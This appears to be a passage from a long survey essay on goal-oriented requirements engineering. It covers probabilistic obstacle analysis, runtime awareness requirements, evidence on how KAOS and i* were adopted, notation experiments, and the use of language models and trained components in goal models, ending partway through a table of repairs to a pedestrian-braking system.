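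Each goal gets an estimated probability of being satisfied, calculated from the likelihood of its obstacles, and a required probability, taken from a regulation or the stakeholders. The gap between the two indicates how severe the obstacles' consequences are.

Suppose that a participant replies on time with probability 0.90, the program reads her constraints correctly with probability 0.95, and she attends with probability 0.98 once she has a date she can make. If the three are independent and all of them are necessary, the probability that everything goes well is:

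0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.84

If the initiator requires 0.90, the engineers should reduce late replies first. Reading constraints perfectly would raise the result only to about 0.88, and perfect attendance only to about 0.86. Raising on-time replies to 0.97, perhaps by having a secretary answer, would be just enough.

Goals are statistically independent if knowing whether one holds doesn't change the probability of another. This may be false here, since a busy person may be more likely both to reply late and to miss the meeting. If the three figures are overall rates, the result could range from 0.83 (if the failures never coincide) to 0.90 (if the other two problems affect only people who reply late). Assuming independence therefore makes little difference for one participant.

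For a group, it matters a great deal whether failures are independent or shared. If everything goes well for each of ten participants with probability 0.84, independently of the others, the probability of a full meeting is only about 0.17. If the only cause of failure were a mail server that affected everyone at once, it would be 0.84. Average attendance would be the same in both cases.

Independence matters even more when one component is meant to cover for another. While analyzing a mine pump, Letier and van Lamsweerde noticed that their design used the same water sensor to start the pump and to raise the alarm if the pump failed. Suppose, for illustration, that the pump fails to start in one of every 100 floods, and the alarm fails to sound equally often. If these failures were independent, they would coincide once in 10,000 floods, but if a broken sensor caused all of them, they would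 coincide once in 100. Letier and van Lamsweerde recommend tracing each quantity down to its components to see whether two goals share one.

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde are less careful on this point. They call two goals dependent if achieving one always means achieving the other, or always means failing to achieve it. They prove that the subgoals in a correct refinement with no unnecessary parts are never dependent in this sense, and treat this as equivalent to statistical independence, which is a stronger condition. For example, the pump can start without the alarm sounding, and vice versa, so the two goals aren't dependent by this definition, but a faulty sensor can make both fail. Engineers have to look for shared causes in the system itself, because the structure of a goal model doesn't show whether its goals are statistically independent.

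### Watching goals in a running system

Design estimates can be wrong, and conditions can change after a system goes into use. In *Reconciling System Requirements and Runtime Behavior* (1998), Feather, Fickas and colleagues proposed handling some of these problems while the system runs. They proposed monitoring the system for deviations from its requirements and assumptions, then bringing its requirements and behavior back into line, for example by changing a setting or even switching to an alternative design.

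Engineers then need to specify which goals to watch and how much failure to accept. *Awareness Requirements for Adaptive Systems* (Souza, Lapouchnian and colleagues, 2011) introduced awareness requirements for this purpose. An awareness requirement concerns the success or failure of another requirement, or the truth of a domain assumption. In the paper's model, each attempt at a goal starts as undecided and ends as succeeded, failed or canceled, and the monitor records these changes. The paper's examples come from an ambulance dispatch system.

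| Type | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Any single failure | Entering the emergency information should never fail. |
| Aggregate | The rate or number of failures | Searching the call database should succeed 95% of the time in each week. |
| Trend | A change in the rate | The monthly success rate for avoiding unnecessary extra ambulances should not fall twice in a row. |
| Delta | The time taken, or another difference | Staff should decide within five minutes whether a call is a duplicate. |
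| Meta | Failures of another awareness requirement | The weekly rule for database searches should hold 75% of the time over a month. |

Souza and colleagues suggest monitoring goals that are critical to the system's purpose, goals that regulations require it to meet, and assumptions such as a working communication network. They also suggest monitoring softgoals once engineers have made them measurable, for instance by defining "fast assistance" as an ambulance arriving within 10 or 15 minutes.

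The response to a violation can become stronger if the problem continues. If database searches fail too often in one week, the system might tag calls as possibly ambiguous. If this weekly limit is exceeded too often over a month, someone should investigate the database. An awareness requirement may refer only to requirements one level below it, which prevents circular definitions.

A response can also change the goal being monitored. In one example, 60% of ambulances should arrive within 10 minutes and 80% within 15, measured daily, and the system sends a message to all its users if ambulances miss these targets. To avoid repeating the message every day, a second rule lowers the targets to 50% and 70% after a failure. The monitor would then record as a success a level of service that originally counted as a failure, so anyone reading the record would need to know which targets were in force.

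To check an awareness requirement, a monitor needs only a record of events and a rule to apply to it. Souza and colleagues compare these requirements to the awareness people have of their own mental states, but the software doesn't have to understand anything. The monitor needs no information about how a component works, but it must be able to observe whatever the goal is about. A meeting scheduler can measure how many people reply within three days, because the requests and replies pass through it, but it can't measure attendance unless someone enters who came.

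The 2011 work covers how to define and monitor these requirements, but leaves a systematic way of designing the responses for later. Detecting a violation also doesn't identify its cause. If on-time replies fall from 90% to 80%, requests may be getting lost, or participants may be reading their e-mail less often. The obstacles that engineers identified during design are possible causes, and monitoring each one separately would show which had become more common. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde later took up this approach in *Runtime Monitoring and Resolution of Probabilistic Obstacles to System Goals*. If nobody listed the cause, the monitor will still detect the fall in replies, but someone will have to find the reason by other means.

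## How usable goal models proved in practice (2004–2026)

People who have built goal models on commercial projects mostly speak well of them, but few other practitioners use them. The favorable accounts come largely from people who devised or promoted the methods. The evidence on adoption comes from surveys and counts of published papers. A few experiments test whether newcomers can read the diagrams.

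### KAOS projects for clients

In a 2004 keynote paper, *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering: A Roundtrip from Research to Practice*, van Lamsweerde reported on the use of KAOS in industry. CEDITI, a spin-off of his university in Belgium, had used the method in about 20 projects. The systems included drug tracking for a pharmaceutical firm, production scheduling for a car maker, copyright management for a publisher and support for a hospital emergency service.

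The meeting scheduler had four assigned goals. Van Lamsweerde reports that seven of the CEDITI systems had 56 to 640 goals and 8 to 315 agents. The requirements documents were typically 100 to 300 pages long. A medium-sized project took three to eight person-months, with one or two consultants working for two to five months.

Modeling accounted for about a third of that effort. Interviews, transcripts and other source material took 43%, while checking the model with stakeholders, negotiating alternatives and revising took only 9%. Any careful method would need the interviews, so the extra effort of using goals is probably closer to the third spent on modeling, or between one and three person-months.

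Most of the projects did no formal analysis. The analysts still found refinement patterns such as the milestone pattern helpful, but they used them informally, to notice missing subgoals and overlooked alternatives. A typical model therefore recorded the analysts' judgment that the subgoals were enough to meet the parent goal, without the proof that KAOS makes possible. Industry mostly used KAOS's diagrams, its "why" and "how" questions, and its assignment of each goal to somebody.

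According to van Lamsweerde, customers in most of the projects agreed that the requirements document was incomparably better than what they had seen before. That is encouraging, but he invented the method, he names no customers, and nobody wrote a version without goals to compare it with. Skilled consultants with several months might have impressed the same customers using another method. He also concedes that the quality of a requirements document is a poor guide to the quality of the finished program, which is one of his reasons for expecting slow adoption.

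### i* in air traffic control

_Using i* in Requirements Projects_, by Maiden, Jones and colleagues at City University in London, describes three air traffic projects that began between 2001 and 2004. They were less closely tied to i* because they hadn't invented it, though they had built it into their own requirements process, RESCUE, and wanted that process to succeed. Their account is especially useful because they explain what went wrong.

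The first project, CORA-2, was a program to help controllers resolve conflicts between aircraft in flight. One analyst drew a dependency diagram with 8 actors and 24 dependencies, all but two of which involved the new program. A planning controller and a tactical controller work as a pair and rely on each other to keep aircraft apart, but the analyst had drawn them as a single actor, so the diagram could not show that reliance. Some of the dependencies were just data flows copied from an earlier diagram. Yu had designed i* to get engineers to look beyond the software, but an analyst could evidently draw a software-centered diagram in i* as easily as in any other notation.

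In a later project, for scheduling the use of UK airspace, the team first listed the dependencies in a table at a workshop with stakeholders. An analyst then turned the table into a diagram, which surprised the team by showing three separate systems with no dependencies between them. This was a mistake in the model. To correct it, the team added several missing dependencies and separated civil from military controllers, who had different goals. This is good evidence that the diagram itself can help, because the same people had looked at the same information in a table without noticing the gap.

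The third project, which lasted ten months, was DMAN, a system for managing departures from large airports such as Heathrow. Its dependency diagram had 15 actors and 46 dependencies. An engineer spent three days applying 19 standard patterns to turn these into written requirements. For example, if the new software depended on another system to achieve a goal, the pattern called for a requirement on each system, plus requirements that the necessary information be timely, reliable, accurate and up to date. This produced 214 new requirements, almost a quarter of the final specification. A program later generated 287 requirements from the same diagram in 12 seconds.

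Those figures are less impressive than they look, since the patterns produced between four and five sentences from each dependency, and many are formulaic. But most of the 214 stayed in the final specification, so the people responsible for it presumably thought them worth keeping.

Maiden and colleagues had to change a good deal before practitioners could use i*. They scheduled three full days of training for analysts because they had found it "easy to use i* badly" and because it differed from anything the analysts knew. At workshops they replaced the diagram with a table whose rows read like sentences, in the form "A depends on B for C". They advised that an effective way to produce a dependency diagram is to "hide" it. They also had to deliver the requirements as text, because stakeholders needed to review them and contractors would be legally bound by them.

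Maiden and colleagues had less success with the second i* diagram, which shows the reasons inside each actor. These diagrams took considerable effort to draw, were hard to manage, and largely repeated what the team was already writing in use cases, which are step-by-step descriptions of how someone uses a system. Maiden and colleagues ended up recommending use cases for most behavior. They kept the i* diagram for narrower jobs: exploring the main actors, goals and tasks before anyone writes the use cases, showing how tasks help or hurt softgoals, and tracing how one use case depends on another.

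### Who uses goal models

Outside projects like these, adoption has been low. In *Visual syntax does matter*, Moody, Heymans and Matulevičius (2010) put the adoption rate of i* at close to zero. Their evidence was a survey of modeling practice in which nobody mentioned i* and the two most popular notations dated from the 1970s. One survey is thin support for such a strong conclusion, but they also cite a 2006 evaluation by Hugo Estrada and others for the view that goal modeling in general had a negligible effect on practice.

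Seven years later, for *Does Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering Achieve Its Goal?*, Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues (2017) sent a questionnaire to 46 requirements engineers from their personal networks. According to Chuniversiteit, a website that summarizes software research, about two-thirds of those who answered knew of goal-oriented methods, but few used them. People who had used a formal method appreciated its benefits but worried about the overhead and whether it would scale to large systems. Others said they hadn't used one because it was difficult to adopt or because they saw no need.

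The sample is small and far from random. Use across the industry may well be lower, because people who know requirements researchers personally are probably more likely than other engineers to have encountered these methods. Many respondents thought in terms of goals and requirements in their daily work, but they didn't agree on what a goal was or how to use one. KAOS and i* each define what a goal is and how to use it, but their definitions differ, so an engineer who says she works with goals may not mean what either method means.

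### What researchers have evaluated

Researchers have put much more work into proposing goal-oriented methods than into finding out whether they help. *Goal-oriented requirements engineering: an extended systematic mapping study* (Horkoff, Aydemir and colleagues, 2019) classified the 246 papers in the field that other researchers had cited at least three times by the end of 2015. About 91% proposed something new. About 29% used a lesser-known framework, usually one that the paper itself introduced and few later papers adopted.

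Some kind of evaluation appeared in 63% of the papers and a case study in 53%, but only 7% contained a controlled experiment. Horkoff and her coauthors Mylopoulos and Giorgini had worked on iStar 2.0 or Tropos, so the count did not come from people hostile to the field.

Mavin and colleagues found case studies in 120 of the same 246 papers. Chuniversiteit reports that 83% of these took place in artificial conditions, which leaves about 20 papers with a case study in a real project. Roughly three-quarters of the 120 were meant to show that a new approach was feasible, and the rest were meant to assess whether an existing approach was useful. Most of the papers reported no feedback from practitioners. A researcher who models the London Ambulance Service from a published report has done a case study in this sense and can learn a lot from it, but can't learn whether the ambulance service would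 have wanted the model.

The balance has not improved since. Jambo, Mendonça and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering: An Updated Systematic Mapping Study*, found 71 papers published from 2021 to 2025. Of these, 41 presented new approaches, 10 evaluated existing methods or tools and 9 applied goal models to a system or prototype. An earlier study had covered 2016 to 2020 using similar categories:

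| Main contribution | 2016–2020 | 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A new approach | 27% | 58% |
| An improvement to an existing method | 32% | 11% |

Jambo and colleagues attribute the change to outside pressure from AI, particularly attempts to combine goal models with language models. Their search required the phrase "goal model" and left out the specialist workshop on i*, so they may have missed some researchers who still work on improving existing methods. The 58% also can't be compared with the 91% from Horkoff and colleagues, because they could put one paper in several categories. Even so, a practitioner looking in 2026 for evidence about a method as old as KAOS or i* would find that researchers had mostly moved on to new ones.

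### Can newcomers read the diagrams?

The notation may be one reason for low adoption. Engineers need customers and managers to check their models, but Caire, Genon and colleagues write in *Visual Notation Design 2.0* that business stakeholders understand requirements notations very poorly.

Moody and colleagues examined i* symbol by symbol, using nine principles for designing diagrams that people can process quickly and accurately. For example, each concept should have exactly one symbol, a symbol's appearance should suggest its meaning, and a notation should provide a way to break up large diagrams. They reported serious flaws. The symbols are abstract shapes, and neither Yu nor later guides explained the choice of shapes. Among other changes, Moody and colleagues recommended dividing the diagram of an actor's reasons into parts and allowing several levels of detail.

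They also tried to draw their own theory in i*, as a goal of effective notation supported by nine subgoals, but the rules of i* didn't allow it. In the version they used, tasks could have parts but goals couldn't, and elements could contribute only to softgoals. iStar 2.0 later removed the first restriction with its single refinement link. The problem lies more in the grammar of i* than in its appearance, but a manager trying to draw something equally simple would have run into it too.

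This kind of analysis predicts that readers will have trouble but doesn't test the prediction. Caire and colleagues tested it with people who had no training in i*. They had novices draw symbols for i* concepts and choose among other novices' drawings, then compared the results with the standard symbols and a set designed by experts. People identified a symbol's meaning more often, and made fewer errors, when its appearance suggested that meaning.

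However, people rarely see a symbol outside a diagram, and the diagram usually has a key. In *On the Impact of Semantic Transparency on Understanding and Reviewing Social Goal Models* (2025), Santos, Gralha and colleagues tested whether better symbols help under these conditions. They took the most recognizable symbol for each concept from Caire's experiments. Of their 57 participants, 51 were students and nearly all were new to i*. The standard symbols were used by 27 participants and the new ones by 30.

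After a seven-minute video tutorial, participants answered a question about one model, looked for planted defects in another, or did both. An eye tracker recorded where they looked. The table gives averages.

| | Standard symbols | New symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Answering: share of the correct elements found | 72% | 68% |
| Answering: eye movements to the key | 165 | 118 |
| Finding defects: share of the planted defects found | 5% | 7% |
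| Finding defects: eye movements to the key | 84 | 141 |

The choice of symbols made no statistically significant difference to accuracy or speed in either task. Santos and colleagues conclude that the new symbols required less visual effort, but this was true only when people were answering the question. When looking for defects, people consulted the key more often with the new symbols and paid more attention to irrelevant parts of the diagram. The most likely explanation for the similar accuracy is that a key makes up for obscure symbols, at least in a small diagram.

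The experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Technical problems left only 12 people in the standard group for each task, and the researchers tested the two groups at different times instead of assigning people at random. The models were fragments of larger ones, chosen to fit on a screen, so the results don't apply to a diagram with 46 dependencies.

How poorly people found defects may matter more than how the symbols compared. Only 9 of the 42 people with usable answers found even one planted defect. This may partly be because the planted defects were syntax errors but the instructions mentioned only "defects", so some people may have been looking for mistakes in the content. Still, both KAOS and i* rely on stakeholders to notice when a model is wrong, and people can apparently learn to get an answer from a diagram in seven minutes while remaining almost unable to review it.

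### Helpful features and obstacles

The industrial reports suggest that three features made a goal useful: someone was responsible for it, people could tell whether it had been met, and it affected a design decision. The evidence is mainly experienced users' observations, and it is stronger for some features than for others.

The best-supported feature is the connection to a design decision, which two separate teams describe. Van Lamsweerde repeatedly saw managers study alternative ways to refine a goal, although they took little interest in standard diagrams of the program's objects. In the DMAN project, the analysts included only one softgoal in the dependency diagram, that the controllers' workload should not increase. They knew that performance and reliability mattered too, but judged them less important for design decisions. Their diagram of the runway controller's reasons then showed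 which new tasks would add to the workload, information that a use case has no place to record.

The only direct evidence on responsibility comes from van Lamsweerde, who lists the assignment of goals to agents among the things that managers examined carefully. The CORA-2 diagram gives some indirect support, because nobody could use it to ask what the two controllers owed each other until it showed them as separate actors.

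Maiden and colleagues used a test of satisfaction to decide where a system ends, which is a common source of argument. They counted an actor as part of the system being designed only if the project would check whether that actor got what it depended on others for. They found this rule simple to apply, and they could repeat it for actors further and further from the software. But many of the goals that customers care about don't fit a yes-or-no test. Several KAOS projects had trouble with goals that need to hold only in a certain percentage of cases, because the analysts had no simple and precise way to reason about them. Letier and van Lamsweerde tried to provide one in their work on measurable quantities, also from 2004.

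The most widely reported obstacle is the size of the models. The air traffic team complained about it, as did practitioners who answered Mavin's questionnaire, and _An extended systematic mapping study about the scalability of i* Models_ treats it as an important challenge for requirements engineering. A model with 640 goals, a figure from CEDITI, may be correct in every part, but the managers who must approve it will not read all of it.

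Effort is also a plausible obstacle, though nobody has measured it well. The CEDITI figures show how much effort goal-oriented projects took, but not how much the same projects would have taken without goal models, or how much rework the models prevented. Engineers who reject the methods as too much overhead are therefore making a reasonable guess, as are the consultants who believe the methods save more work than they add.

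The case against the notation is weaker. Experts object to the symbols and novices often can't identify them in isolation, but Santos and colleagues found no sign that replacing them helps people use a small diagram with a key. The air traffic control experience also suggests that the notation wasn't the main obstacle, since the team could collect the dependencies at workshops without the symbols. If it had been, using a table instead would presumably have made adoption easier.

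### Drafting goal models with language models

If effort is one of the main obstacles, a program that drafts the model could help considerably. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Goal Extraction in Requirements Engineering*, Arnaudo, Coppola and colleagues (2026) tested such a program on four software projects, including the London Ambulance Service, a hospital management system and a program for urban maintenance.

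The program starts from a written description of the project. It first lists the actors, meaning the kinds of people who will use the software. It then lists each actor's high-level goals and breaks these into low-level goals, each of which should correspond to a single action with the software. GPT-4 produces the answer at each step, and a second model, Llama 3.3, scores it out of 10. If the score is below 8.5, GPT-4 gets Llama's criticism and tries again, up to three rounds.

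In the last step, the program identified low-level goals with 61% accuracy. Arnaudo and colleagues conclude that it can speed up an analyst's work but can't replace the analyst. The second model's criticism seems to have helped only a little, since accuracy fell slightly without it. GPT-4 did better with criticism alone than with worked examples alone, but combining the two brought no further gain. The second model needed examples of major and minor errors, because without them it gave every answer much the same score.

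The 61% figure is a poor guide to what language models can do now. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and much more capable models were available by the time the study appeared. A newer model might well draft these lists far more accurately. The researchers also tried only a few ways of prompting GPT-4.

Other limits come from the task, and a better model would not remove them. The program looks only for functional goals, which are things the software should do. Arnaudo and colleagues left out qualities such as speed and ease of use because they might have produced an unmanageable number of goals. But those are the softgoals that managers and analysts used to choose between designs. The program also doesn't decide which goals belong to the software and which to people or devices, so its output includes nothing like the expectation that participants turn up to a meeting. An engineer could start a KAOS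 or i* model from its list of goals, but would still have to do much of the useful work.

It also needs a description to start from. In the CEDITI projects, interviews and source material took more of the consultants' time than modeling did, and for a new system that work comes first. When a description doesn't mention any actors, GPT-4 is instructed to infer them from the typical users of similar software, and to infer their goals from its understanding of what such people typically need.

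This changes what it means to say that an actor has a goal. In Tropos, the stakeholders decide which goals they have, whereas the goals listed for a hospital nurse in a drafted model may be a guess about what nurses generally want, much like van Lamsweerde's guess about what a thief would want from a bank. The guess may be good, and it might remind an analyst to ask about night shifts. But the nurse still has to confirm it, and checking models with stakeholders took only 9% of the effort at CEDITI and was done very badly by novices in the experiment with planted defects.

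Jambo and colleagues found that researchers had proposed several ways to generate goal models automatically but few ways to verify the results. Verification is more urgent when drafts take so little time to produce. A consultant who spent weeks building a model learned a good deal about the organization and noticed many of her own mistakes along the way. Someone who receives 300 plausible goals in a few minutes has to find the wrong ones by reading, without that experience.

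## Trained components in goal models (2018–2026)

Engineers can use a trained model to draft a goal model, but they may also need to assign goals to a trained model. Suppose the participants in a meeting answer the scheduling program in ordinary e-mails, such as "any day that week except Thursday, unless it's after four". The engineers add a trained component that reads each message and records which dates its sender has ruled out. The component's goal is for the record to match the message, which is an ordinary accuracy goal in KAOS. The difficulty comes after the engineers state the goal, because nobody writes the instructions that would satisfy it.

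### Examples in place of a specification

To build the e-mail reader, the engineers collect old e-mails and label each one with the dates its sender ruled out. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's answers mostly match the labels. The labeled e-mails replace much of the written specification. According to *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019), written requirements for such a system can't fully define its preconditions and functions, so examples have to define the rest.

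Labeled examples are a weaker specification than a written rule. A rule about exceptions applies to every e-mail that contains one, but 200 labeled e-mails with exceptions establish the right answers only for those 200, and how the model handles the next one depends on its training. Ishikawa and Matsuno (2018) concluded in *Continuous Argument Engineering* that nobody can deduce how a trained component will behave on untested inputs. They proposed that engineers accept this uncertainty and keep updating their arguments that a system is dependable.

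Training also disrupts the usual order of work. *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2019) cites a survey by Fuyuki Ishikawa and Nobukazu Yoshioka in which requirements engineering ranked as the most difficult activity in building such systems. Customers and developers normally agree on requirements at the start and inspect the result at the end, but they can't estimate or guarantee a trained component's accuracy beforehand. A meeting initiator can ask for a component that reads 95% of e-mails correctly, but her contractor can't honestly promise this before collecting the e-mails and training a model.

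### Early responses

Ishikawa and Matsuno (2020), in *Evidence-driven Requirements Engineering for Uncertainty of Machine Learning-based Systems*, recorded uncertainty about whether each goal is feasible in the goal model itself. *Data Requirement Goal Modeling for Machine Learning Systems* (Yamani, AlAmoudi and colleagues, 2025) describes the method: every goal starts with the status "feasibility unknown", which changes to "validated" or "invalidated" after an experiment or an implementation. Engineers therefore have to try a goal to learn whether the system can meet it, whereas in classical KAOS they can usually tell by reading the goal's formula and the agent's list of inputs and outputs.

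Other researchers modeled the people and data around the trained component. GR4ML, which Eric Yu developed with Soroosh Nalchigar and others, connects a project's business view, analytics design view and data preparation view (Habiba, Haug and colleagues, 2024, *How mature is requirements engineering for AI-based systems?*). A manager can use these views to trace a business aim to the algorithm and data meant to serve it.

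Sothilingam and Yu, in *Managing Collaborative Decision-Making and Trade-offs in ML Development*, object that GR4ML doesn't show how one team member's choice affects another's goals, and they use i* to show this. In their example, a data scientist picks a performance measure that causes a colleague's fairness goal to fail, and the two have to revise their choices together. The actors are the people who build the trained model, and the model is only their product, so the question of its goals doesn't come up.

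Yamani and colleagues represented the dataset as an actor. Their "data actor" has softgoals such as completeness and balance, and a team that can't satisfy them should clean the data or choose another dataset. A dataset doesn't act, so the actor symbol is only a convenient way to group the requirements on it. Giving an actor goals in this notation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it pursues them.

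In *MoDALAS*, Langford, Chan and colleagues present a framework that evaluates a KAOS model at run time to decide whether to trust a trained component in the current conditions. One demonstration used a construction-site rover whose object detector was trained mostly on clear-weather images. A second trained model uses the same camera image to predict how much conditions such as a dust cloud will reduce the share of objects the detector finds. If the predicted loss is between 5% and 10%, the rover slows down and keeps a greater distance from objects. If it is above 10%, the rover can stop.

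The second model learns from adverse conditions that engineers thought to simulate, so a condition that nobody simulated could mislead both models. Still, the design doesn't require anyone to assume that the detector always works, and it puts the response to a failure in ordinary code.

Goal models remained a minor approach in this area. Habiba and colleagues reviewed 126 papers on requirements engineering for AI published up to July 2023 and found eight that used goal-oriented methods. Specification was among the most common difficulties. Researchers again favored new methods, with thirty papers proposing ways to specify requirements and only three using an existing one.

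### KAOS in a law-enforcement project

Alrajeh, Nowack and colleagues (2026) tried an existing method on a real project in *Data-Dependent Goal Modeling for ML-Enabled Law Enforcement Systems*. Since late 2020, researchers from four academic institutions have worked with a UK law-enforcement agency on a system that helps investigators decide which suspects to examine first in cases of online sexual offending against children. The investigators have far more chat logs, forum posts and other material than they can read.

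Psychologists on the team interviewed 11 investigators. Security rules allowed them to keep only summary notes. Two researchers separately derived goals from the notes and then compared their lists, which had 429 goals in common and 474 that they needed to discuss. After removing duplicates, the team had 557 goals, of which 58 concerned qualities of the system and 499 concerned what it should do. The team classified 203 of the 499 as assumptions about the environment and judged 30 of the remaining 296 to be within the scope of a prototype.

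Of the 30 goals that Alrajeh and colleagues call "software requirements", 15 went to trained models, 13 to ordinary software and two to investigators. In strict KAOS terms, the two assigned to people are expectations. The team had started with 557 goals, so fewer than 3% went to trained models. Although the project was about machine learning, most of the analysis concerned other things, including what the people would have to do.

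Some of those duties exist only because the trained models make mistakes. In the goal model, every prediction is advice that investigators must check and sign off on before anyone acts on it. Investigators are also expected to flag biased results, which the team uses in retraining. Another agent, a data protection officer, must approve each dataset before the team trains a model on it.

### When refinement depends on the data

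Investigators wanted to prevent "high harm" but meant different things by it. Analysts on any KAOS project would have had to ask for a definition. This team also had to find something in the text that a model could learn to recognize, and people had to label enough examples of it.

The psychologists and linguists labeled text from 339 cases with codes for behavior and for features of language. The list of behavioral codes grew from 351 to 636, and the team applied them to 88,976 passages. It then matched the codes to 30 objects that the goals referred to, such as a category of offense, but used only 106 of the behavioral codes (17%). Later rounds of labeling concentrated on codes relevant to goals.

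Labeling before the goal model was finished helped the team find out which goals the data could support, and sometimes revealed a better way to break a goal down. When an object had no matching code, the team added a code, asked for more data or changed the goal. If none of these worked, it marked the goal as infeasible.

The data also affected how far to refine a goal. A very narrow subgoal could have too few training examples, while a broad one produced a mixed dataset that models learned badly and investigators found hard to trust. Finding the right level was partly trial and error.

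Several KAOS notions changed their meaning once the agent was a trained model:

| Notion | Ordinary software | Trained model in this project |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | A list of what the component monitors and controls | Reconstructed from the input text and the training labels |
| Monitorability | The component has the necessary input or lacks it | Depends on whether the text contains signs of the thing and the model recognizes them reliably |
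| Realizability | Some possible behavior of the component would meet the goal | Also depends on whether there are enough suitable examples to learn from |
| Post-condition | True after every operation | Replaced by minimum scores on labeled data |
| Responsibility | Follows from what the component can monitor and control | Provisional, and open to change after testing |

The change to monitorability has the widest effects. An engineer can read the design of an ambulance dispatch program to find out whether it has an input for each vehicle's location. A model that reads chat logs receives the whole text, but whether it can detect a particular kind of behavior depends on how people write about that behavior and on what the model has learned. An engineer therefore can't tell from the model's inputs alone what it can detect.

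The team therefore assigned goals to trained models provisionally. It gave a model a goal only if the team had labels for that goal and the text contained some evidence about it. It gave goals that required great precision, such as those involving legal thresholds, to investigators or ordinary software. When a model performed badly in tests, the team changed the labels, revised the goal or gave it to a different agent.

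Some of these limits come from the models the team used. Half the prototype's goals relied on BERT, a 2018 language model that needs labeled examples of each feature it has to recognize. A current language model could attempt many of these goals from a written description, without training examples. The team would still need labeled examples to test whether the model met each goal.

### Thresholds in place of post-conditions

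An operation in KAOS normally has conditions that must be true before and after it. A trained model's operation is a single inference: it takes a passage of text, x, and returns a probability that the passage has a certain feature. Alrajeh and colleagues specified this operation in three parts. They described the input, then the mapping from x to P(feature | x), and finally the scores that the model must reach, for example:

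precision ≥ 0.75, recall ≥ 0.85

Precision is the share of flagged passages that have the feature, and recall is the share of passages with the feature that the model flags. The team prioritized recall because missing a relevant suspect seemed riskier than a false alarm, and it recorded this preference as a softgoal.

The prototype contained 15 BERT models and 10 models of another kind, inductive logic programming (ILP) learners, which learn logical rules and can make do with less data. Alrajeh and colleagues report results for three features:

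| Labeled examples | BERT: precision | BERT: recall | ILP: precision | ILP: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 957 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 664 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 72 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

If the example thresholds applied to all three features, BERT would meet them on the first and the ILP learner on the third. Neither would meet them on the second, where BERT's recall is too low and the ILP learner falls short on both measures. Having alternatives, which the team represented as an OR-refinement, is useful, but someone would still have to collect more data for the second feature, accept a lower threshold or give the goal to a person.

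A threshold guarantees much less than a post-condition. A recall threshold of 0.85 allows a model to miss 15 of every 100 relevant passages, and engineers can't tell from the score which 15. The score is also an estimate. If the perfect recall in the last row came from a test with 14 relevant passages, a model that finds only 80% of such passages in the long run would still find all 14 about 4% of the time.

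Another problem with precision is that it depends on how common the feature is. If 500 of 1,000 test passages have the feature, a model that finds 470 of them and wrongly flags 41 others has the precision of 0.92 and recall of 0.94 shown in the first row. In everyday use, perhaps only 50 passages in 1,000 have the feature. With the same error rates, the model finds 47 of them and wrongly flags about 78 others, so its precision drops to about 0.38 and most of its warnings are false. A precision threshold therefore contains a hidden domain assumption about how often the feature occurs.

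Alrajeh and colleagues show that a large team could use KAOS to organize this kind of project and trace each model back to something investigators wanted, but not that KAOS made the system better. They built the system themselves, had no comparison project without KAOS, and warn against generalizing beyond the teams they interviewed. They also propose extending KAOS with "data realizability", an explicit record of whether the available data make an assignment feasible.

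### From a failure to an obstacle

REAL, a method from Bennaceur and colleagues, searches for places where a model's mistakes are concentrated and describes those places as obstacles. An overall score doesn't show where they are. Their example is a car that should brake for pedestrians, with a trained detector that finds pedestrians in camera images and a hand-written controller that applies the brakes.

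Engineers first describe the domain as a set of scenarios, written D(θ), where θ stands for details such as the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction, and the weather. A search program combines these details according to a grammar and favors combinations that make the car violate a requirement. A driving simulator then runs each scenario. Engineers pass a failure on to requirements analysis only if two things are true:

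D(θ), S ⊭ R

Φ(D(θ)) = true

In the first line, the system's behavior, S, doesn't meet the requirement, R, in that scenario. Φ tests whether the scenario is admissible, meaning physically plausible and within the conditions for which the engineers intend the system. Bennaceur and colleagues call a failure "valid" if the scenario passes this test and "spurious" if it doesn't. They treat extreme fog as out of scope, but 50% fog in the simulator is plausible on a real road, so failures at that setting are valid.

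The experiments varied one or two conditions at a time. With weather and clothing held constant, the detector consistently failed to recognize children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes, while its detection of adults was fairly stable. It also failed in some runs at short distances, with some bright clothing, and in fog. Bennaceur and colleagues sorted the failures by hand into three groups: small pedestrians, poor contrast or cluttered backgrounds, and reduced visibility. They treated each group as an obstacle to the goal of detecting pedestrians.

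Engineers had to run the trained detector to discover the obstacle "the pedestrian is a child". They could not have found it as van Lamsweerde and Letier did, by negating the goal and reasoning from domain knowledge, because nothing about children or roads implies that a camera system will miss children. Such an obstacle is specific to one detector and can disappear after retraining, whereas aquaplaning separates an aircraft's wheel speed from its ground speed whatever software is on board.

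The search can find only failures that the grammar can express. The reported experiments didn't include a dog running into the road or a pedestrian falling over. Engineers can add such events only after somebody thinks of them, and Bennaceur and colleagues don't claim that their list of failures is complete.

Engineers can restore D, S ⊨ R by narrowing D, for instance by declaring that the system isn't meant for fog. This is reasonable if something keeps the car from relying on the system in fog. Otherwise the entailment holds in the model, but the pedestrian is in the same danger. A narrower domain should therefore come with a new goal, such as detecting fog and handing control to the driver, and an agent to meet it.

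### Repairing the braking system

Bennaceur and colleagues tried repairs to the detector, its training data, the controller and the requirements:

| Repair | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Larger detector | Replaced the small version of the detector with a medium one | The accuracy score rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but braking at short distances was still too late. |
| Fine-tuning | Trained the small detector further on 1,000 labeled examples of child pedestrians | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 0% in nominal weather. Successful braking in 50% fog rose from 0% to 100%. |
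| Small update | Retrained on 50 labeled failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%, and the failures with children and in fog remained. |
| Cautious braking | Started braking at 30% confidence and braked fully above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8%, or 2 of 25 runs. |
| Clearer requirements | Stated visibility limits, thresholds and what braking the system guarantees when uncertain | No separate collision figure |

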